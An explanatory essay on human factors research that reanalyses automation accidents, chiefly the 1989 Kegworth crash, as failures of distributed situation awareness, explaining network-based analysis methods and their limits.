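# Reanalysing automation accidents as failures of distributed awareness

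## From the operator who lost awareness to the system that lost it

The French authority that investigated the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 attributed it in large part to the pilots, who had not understood what their aircraft was doing. In aviation safety terms, the crew had lost situation awareness. Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, used the same investigation report but concluded that the crew, the cockpit and the aeroplane's systems had lost situation awareness together.

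The difference matters because each explanation leads to a different remedy. An airline that believes its pilots lost awareness will retrain or discipline them, while one that believes the system lost it will look at what the displays showed, what each pilot could see of the other's actions and what the crew had agreed beforehand. Since the 2000s, a group of human factors researchers (who study how people work with equipment and with each other) has reanalysed a series of accident reports as cases where the system lost awareness. Automation accidents suit this approach because so much of the relevant information is in sensors and computers.

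### Situation awareness and its three levels

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around one, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the standard model, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, these are three levels called perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot approaching an airport, for example, sees the airspeed falling (perception). She understands that the wing is coming close to a stall, in which it no longer produces enough lift (comprehension). She expects it to stall within seconds unless she lowers the nose or extends the flaps, the panels that enlarge the wing for slow flight (projection). An error at the first level usually leads to errors at the other two, because a pilot who misreads the speed will also misjudge the danger.

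Automation can weaken all three levels in a person who only monitors it. A pilot flying by hand learns about the aircraft from how it responds to each movement of the controls, and an odd response is a warning. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot has to get the same knowledge by watching instruments that show nothing wrong for hours, and people are poor at that sort of watching. Comprehension suffers too, because an automatic system may correct for a growing fault so smoothly that everything looks normal until the system reaches its limit and disconnects. And a person who does not know which mode the automation is in cannot predict what it will do next. The problem is worst at the handover, when the operator must rebuild all three levels in a few seconds, in a situation that is already abnormal.

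Accident researchers readily adopted the concept. In *A systemic perspective of situation awareness*, Masys (2005) cited a study of major air carriers that linked 88 per cent of accidents involving human error to problems with situation awareness. Masys, however, argued that awareness in aviation is spread across people, groups and machines. He reanalysed the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, from this perspective, using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats people and machines as parts of one network.

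### Distributed cognition: how a cockpit remembers

The idea of looking beyond one person's mind predates these reanalyses and comes from distributed cognition. This line of research holds that a group of people and their tools can remember and calculate as a unit, and that researchers can study that unit directly. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins applied it to the MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. He drew on more than 100 flights he had observed from airline cockpits.

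Hutchins studied how an airline crew keeps track of the speeds it needs while slowing for landing. The crew must extend the flaps in stages, each at a speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Some 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still little to do, one pilot reads the weight from a display and opens a booklet of printed cards at the matching page. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the lowest manoeuvring speed with the wing in its normal cruising shape, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps fully extended. The pilots then slide small pointers, known as speed bugs, round the rim of both airspeed dials to the critical speeds. After that, they only have to watch a needle approach a marker and don't need to recall any numbers. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. In his account, the bugs don't improve the pilot's own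 memory but give the pilot the easier job of judging whether two things are close together.

The two pilots also use airspeed differently. On the final approach, the pilot flying, who handles the controls, checks whether the needle lines up with an orange bug at the target speed. The pilot not flying has to call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of the bug covers about ten knots on the dial, so the speed is within the limit if the needle points anywhere at it, and this pilot can judge the deviation without subtracting. The designers never anticipated this use. A call such as "five knots fast" lets the pilot flying follow the speed by ear while watching the glide path and the runway. Each pilot has the information the job requires without both having the same thing in mind.

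Hutchins's choice of unit helps accident researchers because they can observe cards, pointers and spoken words, but not a pilot's mind. After a crash that kills the pilots, investigators may still have the voice recording and instrument data. His account also bears on the problem of monitoring, because he thought that computing the speeds, saying them aloud and setting the bugs probably helped the pilots remember them. If so, a cockpit that sets the bugs automatically saves the crew some work but removes an opportunity to learn the speeds.

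### Distributed situation awareness: agents and transactions

In 2006, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues did the same for awareness in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. Distributed situation awareness (DSA) is the view that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines and arises from their interactions. They defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", meaning the information held by the people and equipment that is in use for the task at that moment. Anything that holds or passes on such information counts as an agent, whether it is a person, display, document, sensor or computer.

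Stanton and colleagues give the example of a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. The analyser senses the gas, compares the level with a threshold and shows that it could be hazardous. A firefighter reads the meter, judges the level to be a risk and decides to leave the building. The incident commander, who has no gas reading and does not need one, sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, infers that the crew is in danger and changes to a defensive plan. Endsley's three levels still apply, but Stanton and colleagues suggest that the agents may divide them up, with the analyser perceiving, the firefighter comprehending and the commander projecting. They write that the analyser has awareness at least in the sense that it holds information relevant to the situation. They do not deny that individuals have their own awareness, but they claim that adding up separate studies of individuals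 will not yield an account of the system.

A transaction is an exchange between agents that changes what the receiver is aware of. Salmon and colleagues describe an agent as receiving information, combining it with what it already has, acting on the result and passing something on, often in another form. The firefighter, for example, takes in a number and passes on a hesitation. A question can also inform the person asked, since a pilot who asks for the airspeed gives the other pilot a clue to what she is working on. A transaction fails when an alarm sounds without changing what anyone understands, or when an exchange never takes place, has the wrong content or breaks off half-way.

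Stanton and colleagues thought that people with different jobs need compatible awareness, not the shared awareness that much work on teams had treated as the goal. Each person's view should support their own task and fit with the others' views, but it need not be identical to them. Sharing everything loads people with knowledge their tasks do not require, delays action and gives some channels more weight than they deserve. It is more useful for each agent to know who is likely to know what. One agent can then make up for a gap in another's awareness, and the system can work well although no single member knows everything. This requires the right information to reach the right agent in time, which did not happen in the accidents.

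The 2006 study examined crews in a Royal Navy simulator of a frigate's operations room, not an accident. The researchers observed the crews, listened in on their radio circuits and interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. They used the interviews to draw up a network of 64 items of knowledge, such as threat, range and intent. Twelve of these had five or more links to others. Five of the twelve were in use while the crew identified targets, and ten while it engaged them. So the knowledge that a ship's crew and its equipment use can be mapped phase by phase, and later reanalyses of accidents depended on this kind of mapping. The study did not test whether a better-connected crew performs better, and Stanton and colleagues said the theory still needed evidence.

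### Dekker's objection and the reply

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, made the sharpest criticism of the older language in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He argued that "loss of situation awareness" cannot cause anything, because it is a judgment made after the event. Once the outcome is known, anybody can point to facts the operator missed, and the phrase only describes the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. Explanations based on it tend to be circular, with investigators attributing the operator's loss of awareness to complacency and then citing that loss as proof that he was complacent.

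By Dekker's account, 85 per cent of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 nevertheless referred to a loss of situation awareness. Prosecutors had also argued that an operator who lost situation awareness was criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people, and a coroner had used the phrase in his verdict on an American air crew whose bomb killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan. In such settings, awareness becomes a duty and any gap in it counts as a breach. Dekker asked his colleagues whether they wanted their discipline, which had always sided with operators, to supply the charge against them.

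Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) replied to Dekker in the same issue of the journal with *Broken components versus broken systems*, and they agreed with most of what he said. They accepted that individuals lose awareness but did not think it useful to call that the cause of an accident. Unlike Dekker, they thought the concept was still usable if the loss of awareness was attributed to the system. Dekker had imagined a barrister questioning a doctor whose patient had died from a combination of drugs that had caused her trouble 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor had not known about the earlier trouble, and so appears guilty. In the reply, the doctor answers that the information existed somewhere in the system but never reached him, and the barrister has to call everyone from the computer programmer to the chief executive.

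In 2007 a truck ran into a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in the Australian state of Victoria, and 11 passengers died. The truck driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. The official investigation found no causal role for the warning devices or the road, and stated that the driver had not responded in time, for reasons it could not determine. Prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues reread the report and pointed out that information about earlier near misses at the crossing had not been shared across the rail system, that the risk assessment tool had given the crossing a rating too low to hasten an upgrade, and that physical features at the site hid the approaching train.

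Their direct answer to the charge of circularity is weaker. They write that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, which belongs to the whole and cannot be reduced to its parts. This describes what kind of thing awareness is but hardly explains why it failed on a particular day. The Kerang list is a better answer because someone can check the records to see whether a near-miss report was passed on. The analyst still draws up the list knowing the outcome, and whether it shifts the blame to the system, as well as the explanation, is a separate question.

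In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) denies that a display or a computer can be aware of anything, as do others. A reader can accept the analysis of transactions without settling this question. The review *State-of-Science* similarly advises practitioners to match the model of awareness to the problem.

### Five accidents

Five accidents between 1988 and 2018 illustrate these ideas, each showing a different failure to pass on information. At Kegworth, England, in 1989, the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine while people elsewhere on board knew which one was faulty. This is the simplest case and was an early subject of this kind of reanalysis. Air France 447 has the most detailed analysis, which covers failed exchanges between instruments, between instruments and pilots, and between the pilots themselves.

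Iran Air 655, the airliner that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, is relevant because the people in the control room misunderstood the situation even though the ship's computer held correct data. They were a larger team than any cockpit crew. The 2016 collision at Williston, Florida, involved one driver and a Tesla running on Autopilot, the maker's system for automatic steering and speed control. It matters here because of the months beforehand, when the driver learned what to expect of the car. At Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian but did not alert the safety driver, the person who must watch the automation and take over when it fails.

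## How a reanalysis is made from an accident report

Researchers base a reanalysis on the published report of someone else's investigation, without visiting the wreckage or interviewing survivors themselves. They break the report's sentences into small pieces of information, then work out which person or device had each piece and whether it reached those who needed it.

Masys made an early attempt to analyse the Überlingen collision at the level of the whole system. The collision-avoidance computer in one airliner had instructed its crew to climb, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo jet that was also descending, on its own computer's instructions. The controller did not know what instructions either computer had given. Studying only the pilots or only the controller would not show how the instructions came to conflict.

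However, the actor-network theory that Masys used gives an analyst little to count. In *A complex network approach to aviation accident analysis*, Griffin, Young and Stanton (2007) instead used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), in which analysts draw separate networks of the tasks, agents and information in an event. They applied it to a well-known aviation accident and noted that nobody had yet used EAST in this way. In their later work on Air France 447, Salmon and colleagues concentrated on the information. They drew what they call a situation awareness network and described each step in enough detail for a reader to follow.

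### Choosing the report and dividing up the event

The choice of report limits the whole reanalysis. Salmon and colleagues worked from a translation of the cockpit voice recording and 16 pages of the French report, which analyse the flight from the time it entered the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of severe weather near the equator. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues had less material when they reanalysed the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. The full official report had not come out, so they used a short preliminary one and news websites. In both cases, the analysts depended on what other people thought worth recording. The French pages are themselves an interpretation of the flight, and nobody involved in the investigation checked the networks that the researchers drew from them.

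The analyst then divides the event into phases, because awareness changes from moment to moment. A single diagram of the whole flight would combine facts that the crew never had at the same time. The analysis of Air France 447 has three phases: from entering the convergence zone until the autopilot disconnected, from then until the captain came back from his rest, and from his return to the impact. The set of agents doing the work changes at each boundary. Even the middle phase, at about a minute and 37 seconds, is long for an emergency, and a fact that reached a pilot in the last few seconds of a phase looks the same in the diagram as one he had throughout.

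### From sentences to a network

Within each phase, the analyst picks out concepts from the text, meaning the things that people and equipment were dealing with, such as ice or airspeed, and notes which ones the text connects. According to one sentence in the French report, the pilot flying briefed the co-pilot relieving the captain on the convergence zone, turbulence and the choice of flight level (the cruising altitude). Salmon and colleagues took four concepts from this sentence (briefing, convergence zone, turbulence and flight level) and linked the briefing to each of the other three. The analyst repeats this for every sentence to build the network for the phase.

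Analysts often describe a network by its density, which is the number of links divided by the number possible. If links have no direction, *n* concepts can have up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The briefing sentence has four concepts, so 4 × 3/2 = 6 links are possible. It contains three, so its density is 3/6, or 0.5. Density runs from 0, where nothing is connected, to 1, where every concept connects to every other, and a high value suggests a well-integrated set of concepts (Plant, 2015, *Investigations into Aeronautical Decision Making using the Perceptual Cycle Model*). Salmon and colleagues did not calculate densities for Air France 447, so the 0.5 is only an illustration.

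The density does not measure whether the right agent had the information in time. The link between "briefing" and "turbulence" records only that one pilot mentioned turbulence to another, not whether the other pilot took it in or whether there was still time to change the route. If the pilot had given the same briefing after the aircraft had entered the storm, the density would still be 0.5.

Density also doesn't distinguish accurate information from inaccurate. To introduce their method, Salmon and colleagues drew a small network in which a pilot flies a plane, checks the airspeed indicator and knows the airspeed, the indicator shows the airspeed, and the plane has both an indicator and an airspeed. All six possible links are present, so the density is 1. It would also be 1 if the indicator showed the wrong speed. Density can also fall as a network grows. If the briefing had covered nine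 topics instead of three, the co-pilot would have learned more, but the network would have had ten concepts and nine of 45 possible links, so its density would have fallen by more than half, to 0.2.

### Finding what was missing

The network shows the information the crew and their equipment were using. Salmon and colleagues also looked for information that, according to the report, the crew or the cockpit systems should have had but lacked. They call these items "missing concepts". They had not done this kind of analysis before.

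In one sentence of the report, the investigators explain why the pilot not flying did not think a stall warning was relevant. They wrote that he was "not necessarily aware" of three things: the other pilot's control inputs, how close the aircraft was to the limits of safe flight, and a change in the mode of the flight controls. The reanalysis lists all three as missing concepts, which makes a possible gap in his knowledge look like a definite one.

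The same list can also mix information that nobody on board had with information that one agent had and another needed. The control inputs belong to the second group, because the pilot making them knew about them. So the analyst next has to name the agents in each exchange. For the control inputs, Salmon and colleagues named both pilots and the sidesticks, the small levers each pilot steers with. Including the equipment affects the choice of remedy, because it leaves open whether a pilot should have spoken or the cockpit should have shown the inputs.

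### The four transaction failures

The analyst then classifies each failed exchange as one of the four types that Salmon and colleagues distinguish. The examples below are invented and all concern a car with a flat tyre.

| Transaction failure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The system needed an exchange, but no agent began it. | A tyre loses air, and the car has no sensor to warn the driver. |
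| Inappropriate | An agent began the exchange but passed on the wrong content. | A faulty sensor reports normal pressure in the flat tyre. |
| Incomplete | An agent began the right exchange but delivered only part of it. | A warning light comes on but does not show which tyre is flat. |
| Misunderstood | The content arrived, but the receiver misread it. | The driver takes the warning light for a reminder to book a service. |

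An absent transaction can be an exchange that normally takes place but did not, as when the battery in a tyre sensor runs out. It can also be an exchange that would have helped but that no procedure or display provided for, as in a car built without the sensor. In the second case, the analyst is comparing the real system with a better one she has imagined, and she can always imagine another useful message. This affects the results, because ten of the 15 failures that Salmon and colleagues list for Air France 447 are absent transactions.

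The types also overlap. A warning light that does not show which tyre is flat could count as an incomplete transaction, or as a complete warning plus an absent message about the tyre's position, so two analysts could agree on every fact and still produce different totals. Salmon and colleagues say that the four types need testing and validation.

Other analysts therefore repeat the coding. For Air France 447, one analyst built the first set of networks. He and a second analyst then recoded the report together and settled their differences by discussion. A third analyst built networks independently, and agreed with the other two more often about which concepts were present than about which were missing. All three then met to produce the published versions.

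### Looking for the key agents

An analyst can also draw a network of the agents themselves, with a link wherever one passes something to another. The usual measure of an agent's importance in such a network is its sociometric status:

sociometric status = (links to the agent + links from the agent) / number of other agents

Suppose two pilots talk to each other, one of them also talks to a controller, and a warning display sends information to both pilots. Each direction of a conversation counts as one link. The pilot who talks to the controller has five links: two with her colleague, two with the controller and one from the display. Dividing by the three other agents gives her a status of 5/3, or about 1.7. Her colleague has a status of 1, and the controller and the display have about 0.7 each. Plant explains that analysts can treat agents with a status above the mean as key. The mean here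 is 1, so the first pilot is the only key agent. Analysts can also compare an agent's status between phases to see whether it became more or less prominent.

Griffin, Young and Stanton (2010), in *Investigating accident causation through information network modelling*, looked for key agents in a similar way, hoping that designers could use the results to improve the flow of information before an accident happened. But sociometric status measures how busy an agent is, so the display in the invented cockpit comes joint last even if it is the only agent with the information that an engine is on fire. Absent transactions make this problem worse. An exchange that never took place adds no link, so an agent that fails to pass on a warning looks less important. The list of failed transactions is therefore often a better guide to an accident than the status scores.

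Both measures also need a baseline, because a density of 0.5 or a status of 1.7 may be ordinary for a flight that lands safely. Griffin and colleagues wanted to use their model to identify what distinguishes accidents from normal operations, but an accident report seldom describes a normal flight in the same detail.

### Perceptual cycle coding

A situation awareness network helps an analyst find out what information was in use during a phase and where it failed to pass between agents. It leaves out what happened inside one person's head, because a link shows that information reached a pilot but not how he interpreted it. It also tends to leave out the company and the regulator, who made their decisions long before the first phase.

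Plant addressed interpretation with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, a person's schema, a mental template built from experience, directs what she looks for and how she interprets it. She acts accordingly, and her action changes what she encounters next. That confirms or revises the schema, and the cycle repeats. Plant gives the example of a pilot whose sense of when to lower the landing gear assumes a descent of about 1,000 feet a minute. If the aircraft is descending faster or more slowly, the same habit will lead him to lower the gear at the wrong moment unless he notices in time.

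To code an accident report, the analyst divides it into segments and marks each one as schema, action or world. In the report on the Kegworth crash, Plant marked the crew's belief that an engine was on fire as schema, the shutdown of the right-hand engine as action, and the end of the noise and shuddering as world. She had colleagues code a sample of segments as a check. She then grouped the segments under the contributory factors listed in the official report and placed each group on a diagram of the cycle. The analyst has to decide beforehand whose cycle to analyse. Plant treated the flight deck as one unit, following Hutchins, but noted that an analyst could treat each person separately or extend the boundary to controllers and managers.

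Perceptual cycle coding is the method to use for finding out why an action made sense to the people who took it. Its weak point is that nobody can observe a schema, so the analyst has to infer it from what people did and later said. In an accident report, the investigators have often already put that evidence into their own words. Treating two pilots as one unit also hides anything only one of them knew. The coding has no separate category for the higher levels of the system, so a manager's decision about training, for instance, appears only as an influence on what the pilots expected or found in front of them.

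Plant later faced the problem of modelling several people at once when she studied a search and rescue helicopter crew. The coding worked on the crew's accounts, but a single cycle could not represent them, so she drew a network in which each schema, action and piece of world information belonged to a particular crew member. She concluded that one person's action becomes part of the world for another, which is close to what the other researchers mean by a transaction. She also found steps that skip the schema. For example, when the winchman climbed back into the helicopter, the winch operator called "safe, safe, safe" with hardly any conscious thought. Plant attributed this shortcut, which Neisser's original model does not show, to the automatic behaviour of experts.

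### AcciMaps and actor maps

Analysts use an AcciMap for decisions made far from the cockpit or the car. This diagram places the decisions behind an accident on levels, from government down to equipment, and joins them with arrows. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced the approach in 1997, using the example of an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir. His version had six levels. Stanton and colleagues used eight for the Tempe crash, with national committees and international influences at the top.

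They began with an actor map, which shows the people and organisations that share responsibility for safety, arranged by level. They identified 19 actors and considered what each had done, or failed to do, that influenced the crash. The resulting AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events. They then drew up 21 possible recommendations across all eight levels, from international standards for road tests to keeping phones in the glovebox.

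An AcciMap helps show how decisions in different organisations combined to make an accident possible. It has no built-in list of actors or types of failure, which makes it easy to use in any industry but leaves the analyst to decide which ones to consider. An analyst who doesn't think of the city's planners, for example, will not find any contribution they made.

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the same crash and judged AcciMap the most suitable for investigating road collisions. This verdict deserves some caution because they based the practical ratings on their own experience of using the methods, and took one set of criteria from Rasmussen's own principles of how accidents happen. They acknowledge that AcciMap could be expected to do well on those principles, but it did not cover one of the seven, the gradual drift of a system from safe to unsafe working. For most of the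 eight methods, they also found little evidence that different analysts would reach the same result.

An AcciMap leaves out the operator's own understanding. Stanton and colleagues list this among its weaknesses, because the diagram records decisions rather than the influences on them and does not specifically identify cognitive factors. The AcciMap of the Tempe crash includes the engineers' decision to disable the car's automatic emergency braking. To find out what the safety driver expected the car to do, an analyst would have to code her side of the event as a perceptual cycle.

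## Kegworth 1989: the faulty engine was known on board but not to the pilots

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, just short of the runway at East Midlands Airport. Its left engine had failed, and the pilots had shut down the healthy right engine. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died and 74 were seriously injured. Trimble (1990) reconstructed the flight from its recorders for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*.

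### From the first vibration to the crash

The aircraft was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when the outer part of a fan blade in the left engine broke off. This unbalanced the fan, making the engine vibrate heavily. It also disturbed the airflow, and the compressor stalled several times, with thuds that shook the walls of the forward galley. Blade tips rubbed against the seals around them, and the air conditioning, which draws its air from the engines, carried a burning smell into the cockpit. No warning light came on there and no alarm sounded.

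The commander took over the controls from the first officer and disconnected the autopilot. He asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", stopped, and said it was the right one. The commander told him to throttle it back, without naming an engine. Only 19 seconds had passed since the vibration began. The crew disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and the first officer closed the right throttle. The shuddering stopped within a second or two.

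Forty-three seconds after the vibration began, the commander ordered the right engine shut down, then decided to wait because things seemed to be running well. Radio calls to the controllers and the airline delayed the crew further, and the first officer shut the engine down at 2 minutes 7 seconds. East Midlands Airport was about five nautical miles away, and the crew began a descent to land there on the left engine.

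That engine seemed to run normally at low power for most of the descent, but it abruptly lost power at a height of 900 feet, 53 seconds before impact. Trimble thought the broken piece of blade had probably lodged inside the engine after the first failure, then come loose and wrecked the fan. The first officer tried to restart the right engine, but the left one could probably no longer supply enough compressed air to turn it. The aircraft struck a field and then the motorway embankment.

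### What the vibration gauge showed

The cockpit had a vibration gauge for each engine. Trimble's team tested the equipment from the wreck and found that the gauge reached the top of its scale within two seconds when the imbalance was this large. The flight recorder stored vibration only once every 64 seconds, so it is less certain how quickly the gauge rose in flight, but the left gauge stayed at its maximum for at least three minutes. The right engine's vibration remained normal until the shutdown. The gauges therefore almost certainly showed which engine was faulty before the first officer named the wrong one, and continued to show it for some time after he shut that engine down.

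Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading. The aircraft had a new electronic display instead of mechanical gauges, and vibration was shown on one of its smaller dials. In place of a needle, the dial had a short lit bar that could appear in any of 31 positions around the edge. Fan speed and exhaust temperature also appeared as figures, with a red light that came on when the reading went over its limit, but vibration had no figures or warning light. At the maximum reading, the bar was close to the oil-quantity figures, which were the same colour and more prominent.

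The scale also could not show how serious the damage was. It ended at five units, a level that people on board should feel but that should not in itself endanger the engine. The investigators estimated that losing the outer part of a fan blade produced about 50 units. A pilot who looked at the gauge would have learned which engine was vibrating, but not that the vibration was about ten times the gauge's maximum.

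The commander said that he rarely looked at these gauges because he thought they were unreliable, as they had been on older aircraft. When the American regulator made vibration gauges compulsory in 1974, it acknowledged that they were less reliable than the engines they monitored. They also reacted to vibration from other sources, such as uneven runways, and operators later removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the commander had flown. The system in the 737-400 filtered out vibration that did not come from the rotating parts of the engine, but the commander's training on the 737 had not drawn his attention to this. The first officer had not flown a jet before the 737, and his training had not presented the gauges as a way to identify a failing engine.

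Both men had learned the new display on a one-day course about the differences between the 737-300 and the 737-400. British Midland had no simulator with this display, so a pilot was likely to see an abnormal reading for the first time in flight, while an engine was failing. The commander had flown the 737-400 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53.

Some evidence counts against blaming the display and the training too heavily. Ten months before the accident, Boeing had issued a bulletin on engine vibration, and British Midland gave a copy to every pilot on its 737s. Boeing defined high vibration as a gauge reading above four units together with vibration that the crew could feel, and told pilots to throttle the engine back but not necessarily shut it down. The AAIB also surveyed 120 British pilots who had used the new display. A large majority found it clear, but 64 per cent of the British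 Midland pilots and 39 per cent of the others said it was not effective in drawing attention to rapid changes. Trimble cautioned that the display was still new to these pilots, and that those from British Midland were generally more critical of it. The survey suggests that pilots could read the display when they looked at it, but that it did little to draw their attention.

The gauge is hard to classify under the four types of transaction failure that Salmon and colleagues later defined. It correctly indicated the faulty engine, and nobody misread it because nobody took in the reading. An analyst could call the transaction absent because the pilots' awareness did not change, but the gauge displayed the information throughout.

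### What people in the cabin saw

Three cabin attendants at the back of the aircraft and many passengers saw fire or sparks from the left engine. Soon after the shutdown, the commander called the flight service manager, who was in charge of the cabin crew, to the cockpit and asked whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The manager correctly said there had. This agreed with what the commander already believed, but it did not help identify which engine was faulty.

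About a minute later the manager came back to say that the passengers were panicking. The commander then announced that the crew had shut down the right engine after trouble with it and would land in about ten minutes. Many of the people listening had seen evidence that he was wrong. Passengers who noticed the word "right" were puzzled, but none mentioned it to the cabin crew. The three attendants said later that they had not heard him name the engine. Trimble suggested that they were busy with their duties and took in only the general sense of the announcement.

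He attributes the silence to everyone assuming that the pilots already knew. Passengers generally believe that a pilot has full information about the aircraft. Some may have thought that the commander had misspoken, or that a bigger problem on the right had caused the flames on the left. The attendants had no reason to doubt that the cockpit instruments showed what they had seen just as clearly. They also knew that an interruption can distract pilots dealing with an emergency, and airline training did not include practice in this kind of co-ordination. Even so, Trimble concluded that any of the three could have prevented the accident by speaking up.

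In terms of distributed situation awareness (DSA), the people in the cabin wrongly assumed that the pilots also knew which engine was faulty. The usual separation between cabin and cockpit, which protects pilots from needless interruptions, also kept this information from reaching them when they needed it.

That message became more useful as the flight went on. After the commander reduced power on the left engine for the descent, its vibration reading gradually fell to two units, only a little above normal. At 20:12, more than seven minutes after the trouble began, he started to review what had happened and asked what indications they had had. He had reached vibration and smoke when controllers called with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency, and he did not return to the question. Trimble thought that with more time the commander might have realised that they could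 have shut down the wrong engine. By then the instruments would hardly have helped him, but the attendants could still have told him where they had seen flames.

The pilots had one more chance to notice the fault on the vibration gauge. Less than five minutes before impact, the commander increased power on the left engine to level off at 3,000 feet, and the vibration reading returned to its maximum. Neither pilot commented on it. The commander was flying by hand, and the first officer was handling the radio and the checklists. Earlier in the descent, the first officer had also spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to program the flight computer for East Midlands.

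### Busy agents and silent ones

Griffin, Young and Stanton's proposed search for key agents could easily miss those that had the correct information at Kegworth. Suppose the network runs from the first vibration until the airline told the crew to divert to East Midlands, and has six agents: the commander, the first officer, the London controllers, the airline's operations desk, the left vibration gauge and the three rear attendants, counted as one. The pilots talked to each other, the first officer to the controllers, and the commander to the airline.

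Each pilot then has four links and a sociometric status of 4/5, or 0.8. The controllers and the airline have 0.4 each. The gauge and the attendants, the only two agents with correct information about the left engine, have 0 because none of their information reached anyone else in the network. Only the pilots are above the mean of 0.4, so they are the key agents. An analyst would probably not include the attendants unless she already knew what they had seen.

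The count also gives every message equal weight, however useful it was. Each radio call adds to the pilots' links and makes the network look better connected, but radio calls interrupted the shutdown checklist, the approach checklist and the commander's review. Better communication at Kegworth would have required fewer radio messages and an additional message from the cabin. Trimble recommended that the aviation authority consider having controllers routinely offer a crew in an emergency its own radio frequency.

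### The belief about the smoke

A network of messages cannot explain why the first officer chose the right-hand engine or why the commander agreed. Plant's perceptual cycle analysis of the accident, first published with Stanton in 2012, started from the commander's explanation. He said afterwards that he had thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin. He believed that the cabin air came mostly from the right-hand engine, so he suspected that engine. In Plant's account, this belief was a schema he had built up over years on other aircraft, and the smoke triggered it and led the crew to shut down the wrong engine. She traces the schema to the 737-300, on which she says it would have been entirely accurate.

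Trimble gives less support to this than Plant's account suggests. He says the commander's reasoning might have suited "other aircraft he had flown" and does not single out the 737-300. The commander had 13,176 flying hours, only 763 of them on any kind of 737, and had spent most of his career as a captain on Viscounts, F27s and DC-9s. Boeing's guide to the differences between the 737-300 and the 737-400 did cover the air conditioning, so the belief could have come from the 737-300, but it could also have come from an older type.

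The belief also probably had little effect. The pilots noticed the fumes in the cockpit, and the commander learned only after the shutdown that there had been smoke in the cabin. On the 737-400, the cockpit gets its air directly from the left engine, so a smell there was, if anything, a sign of trouble on the left. Trimble doubted that the commander's ideas about the air conditioning influenced him much in the few seconds before he acted. He thought the commander more likely accepted the first officer's answer provisionally, believing that the first officer had seen something definite on the instruments. The first officer could not remember what he had seen.

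Plant treats the flight deck as one unit, which is a disadvantage here. She attributes the belief about the smoke to "the pilots", but only the commander reported it, and the first officer named the engine. With a separate cycle for each man, the analyst would have to explain the first officer's choice without the smoke. Trimble offers two possible explanations. The first officer may have looked at the left engine's readings only during the six seconds between surges when they were fairly stable. He had also been flying until the commander took over without saying anything, so he suddenly had to interpret engine instruments he had been watching less closely.

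Other schemas have better support. The commander's distrust of vibration gauges fits his statement and the equipment's history. Trimble noted that nearly every engine problem in a flight simulator ended with the crew shutting an engine down, and was not surprised that these pilots did what they had practised. An analyst can check a training programme without relying on a pilot's memory of his reasoning.

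### Why the shuddering stopped

The pilots believed the right engine was damaged, and when they throttled it back, the noise and shuddering stopped. In Plant's account, this apparent proof confirmed their schema. She calls the timing a chance occurrence, but Trimble's analysis of the engine data shows that it was only partly chance.

While the left engine was stalling, its fan speed fell from a steady 99 per cent to as low as 74 per cent, and the autothrottle kept adjusting the throttle in response. When the crew disconnected the autothrottle, it had by chance just set the left throttle slightly below the normal climb position. The throttle stayed there, and the small reduction in power was apparently enough for the damaged engine to recover from its stalls. The first officer closed the right throttle at almost the same moment, but the crew probably stopped the shuddering by disconnecting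 the autothrottle.

If this is correct, the shuddering might well have stopped whichever throttle the first officer had closed, so its stopping was not evidence of which engine was at fault. The pilots had no way of knowing that. Trimble did not regard throttling back the right engine as a fatal mistake in itself. Without clear readings, a commander could reasonably reduce power on each engine in turn to find the one that was vibrating. At Kegworth the first trial appeared to succeed, so nobody tried the left engine. With the right engine throttled back, the pilots also could no longer compare the left engine with one running normally.

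The unbalanced fan was still vibrating. The flight recorder registered the vibration and many passengers felt it, but the pilots apparently did not. The commander said that the smell and smoke cleared as soon as they had shut down the right-hand engine, and that this finally convinced him it was the faulty one. Trimble wrote that only an exceptional crew would have questioned whether the shutdown had caused such a welcome result.

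### What the reanalysis adds to the official report

Trimble attributed the accident to the crew shutting down the right engine after a fan blade had fractured in the left engine, which later lost most of its thrust. He listed five factors that contributed to the crew's response, and Plant organised her analysis around the same five.

| Contributing factor in Trimble's report | Plant's explanation |
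|---|---|
| The combination of vibration, noise, shuddering and smell was outside the pilots' training and experience. | They had no accurate schema for it and relied on what they knew from other aircraft. |
| They reacted too early and contrary to their training. | Familiar cues triggered an automatic response. |
| They did not take in the engine readings before throttling back. | The commander's habitual scan left out the vibration gauges. |
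| The noise and shuddering stopped as they throttled back the right engine. | The result matched their expectation and so confirmed it. |
| Nobody told them about the flames. | They received no information that could have corrected their schema. |

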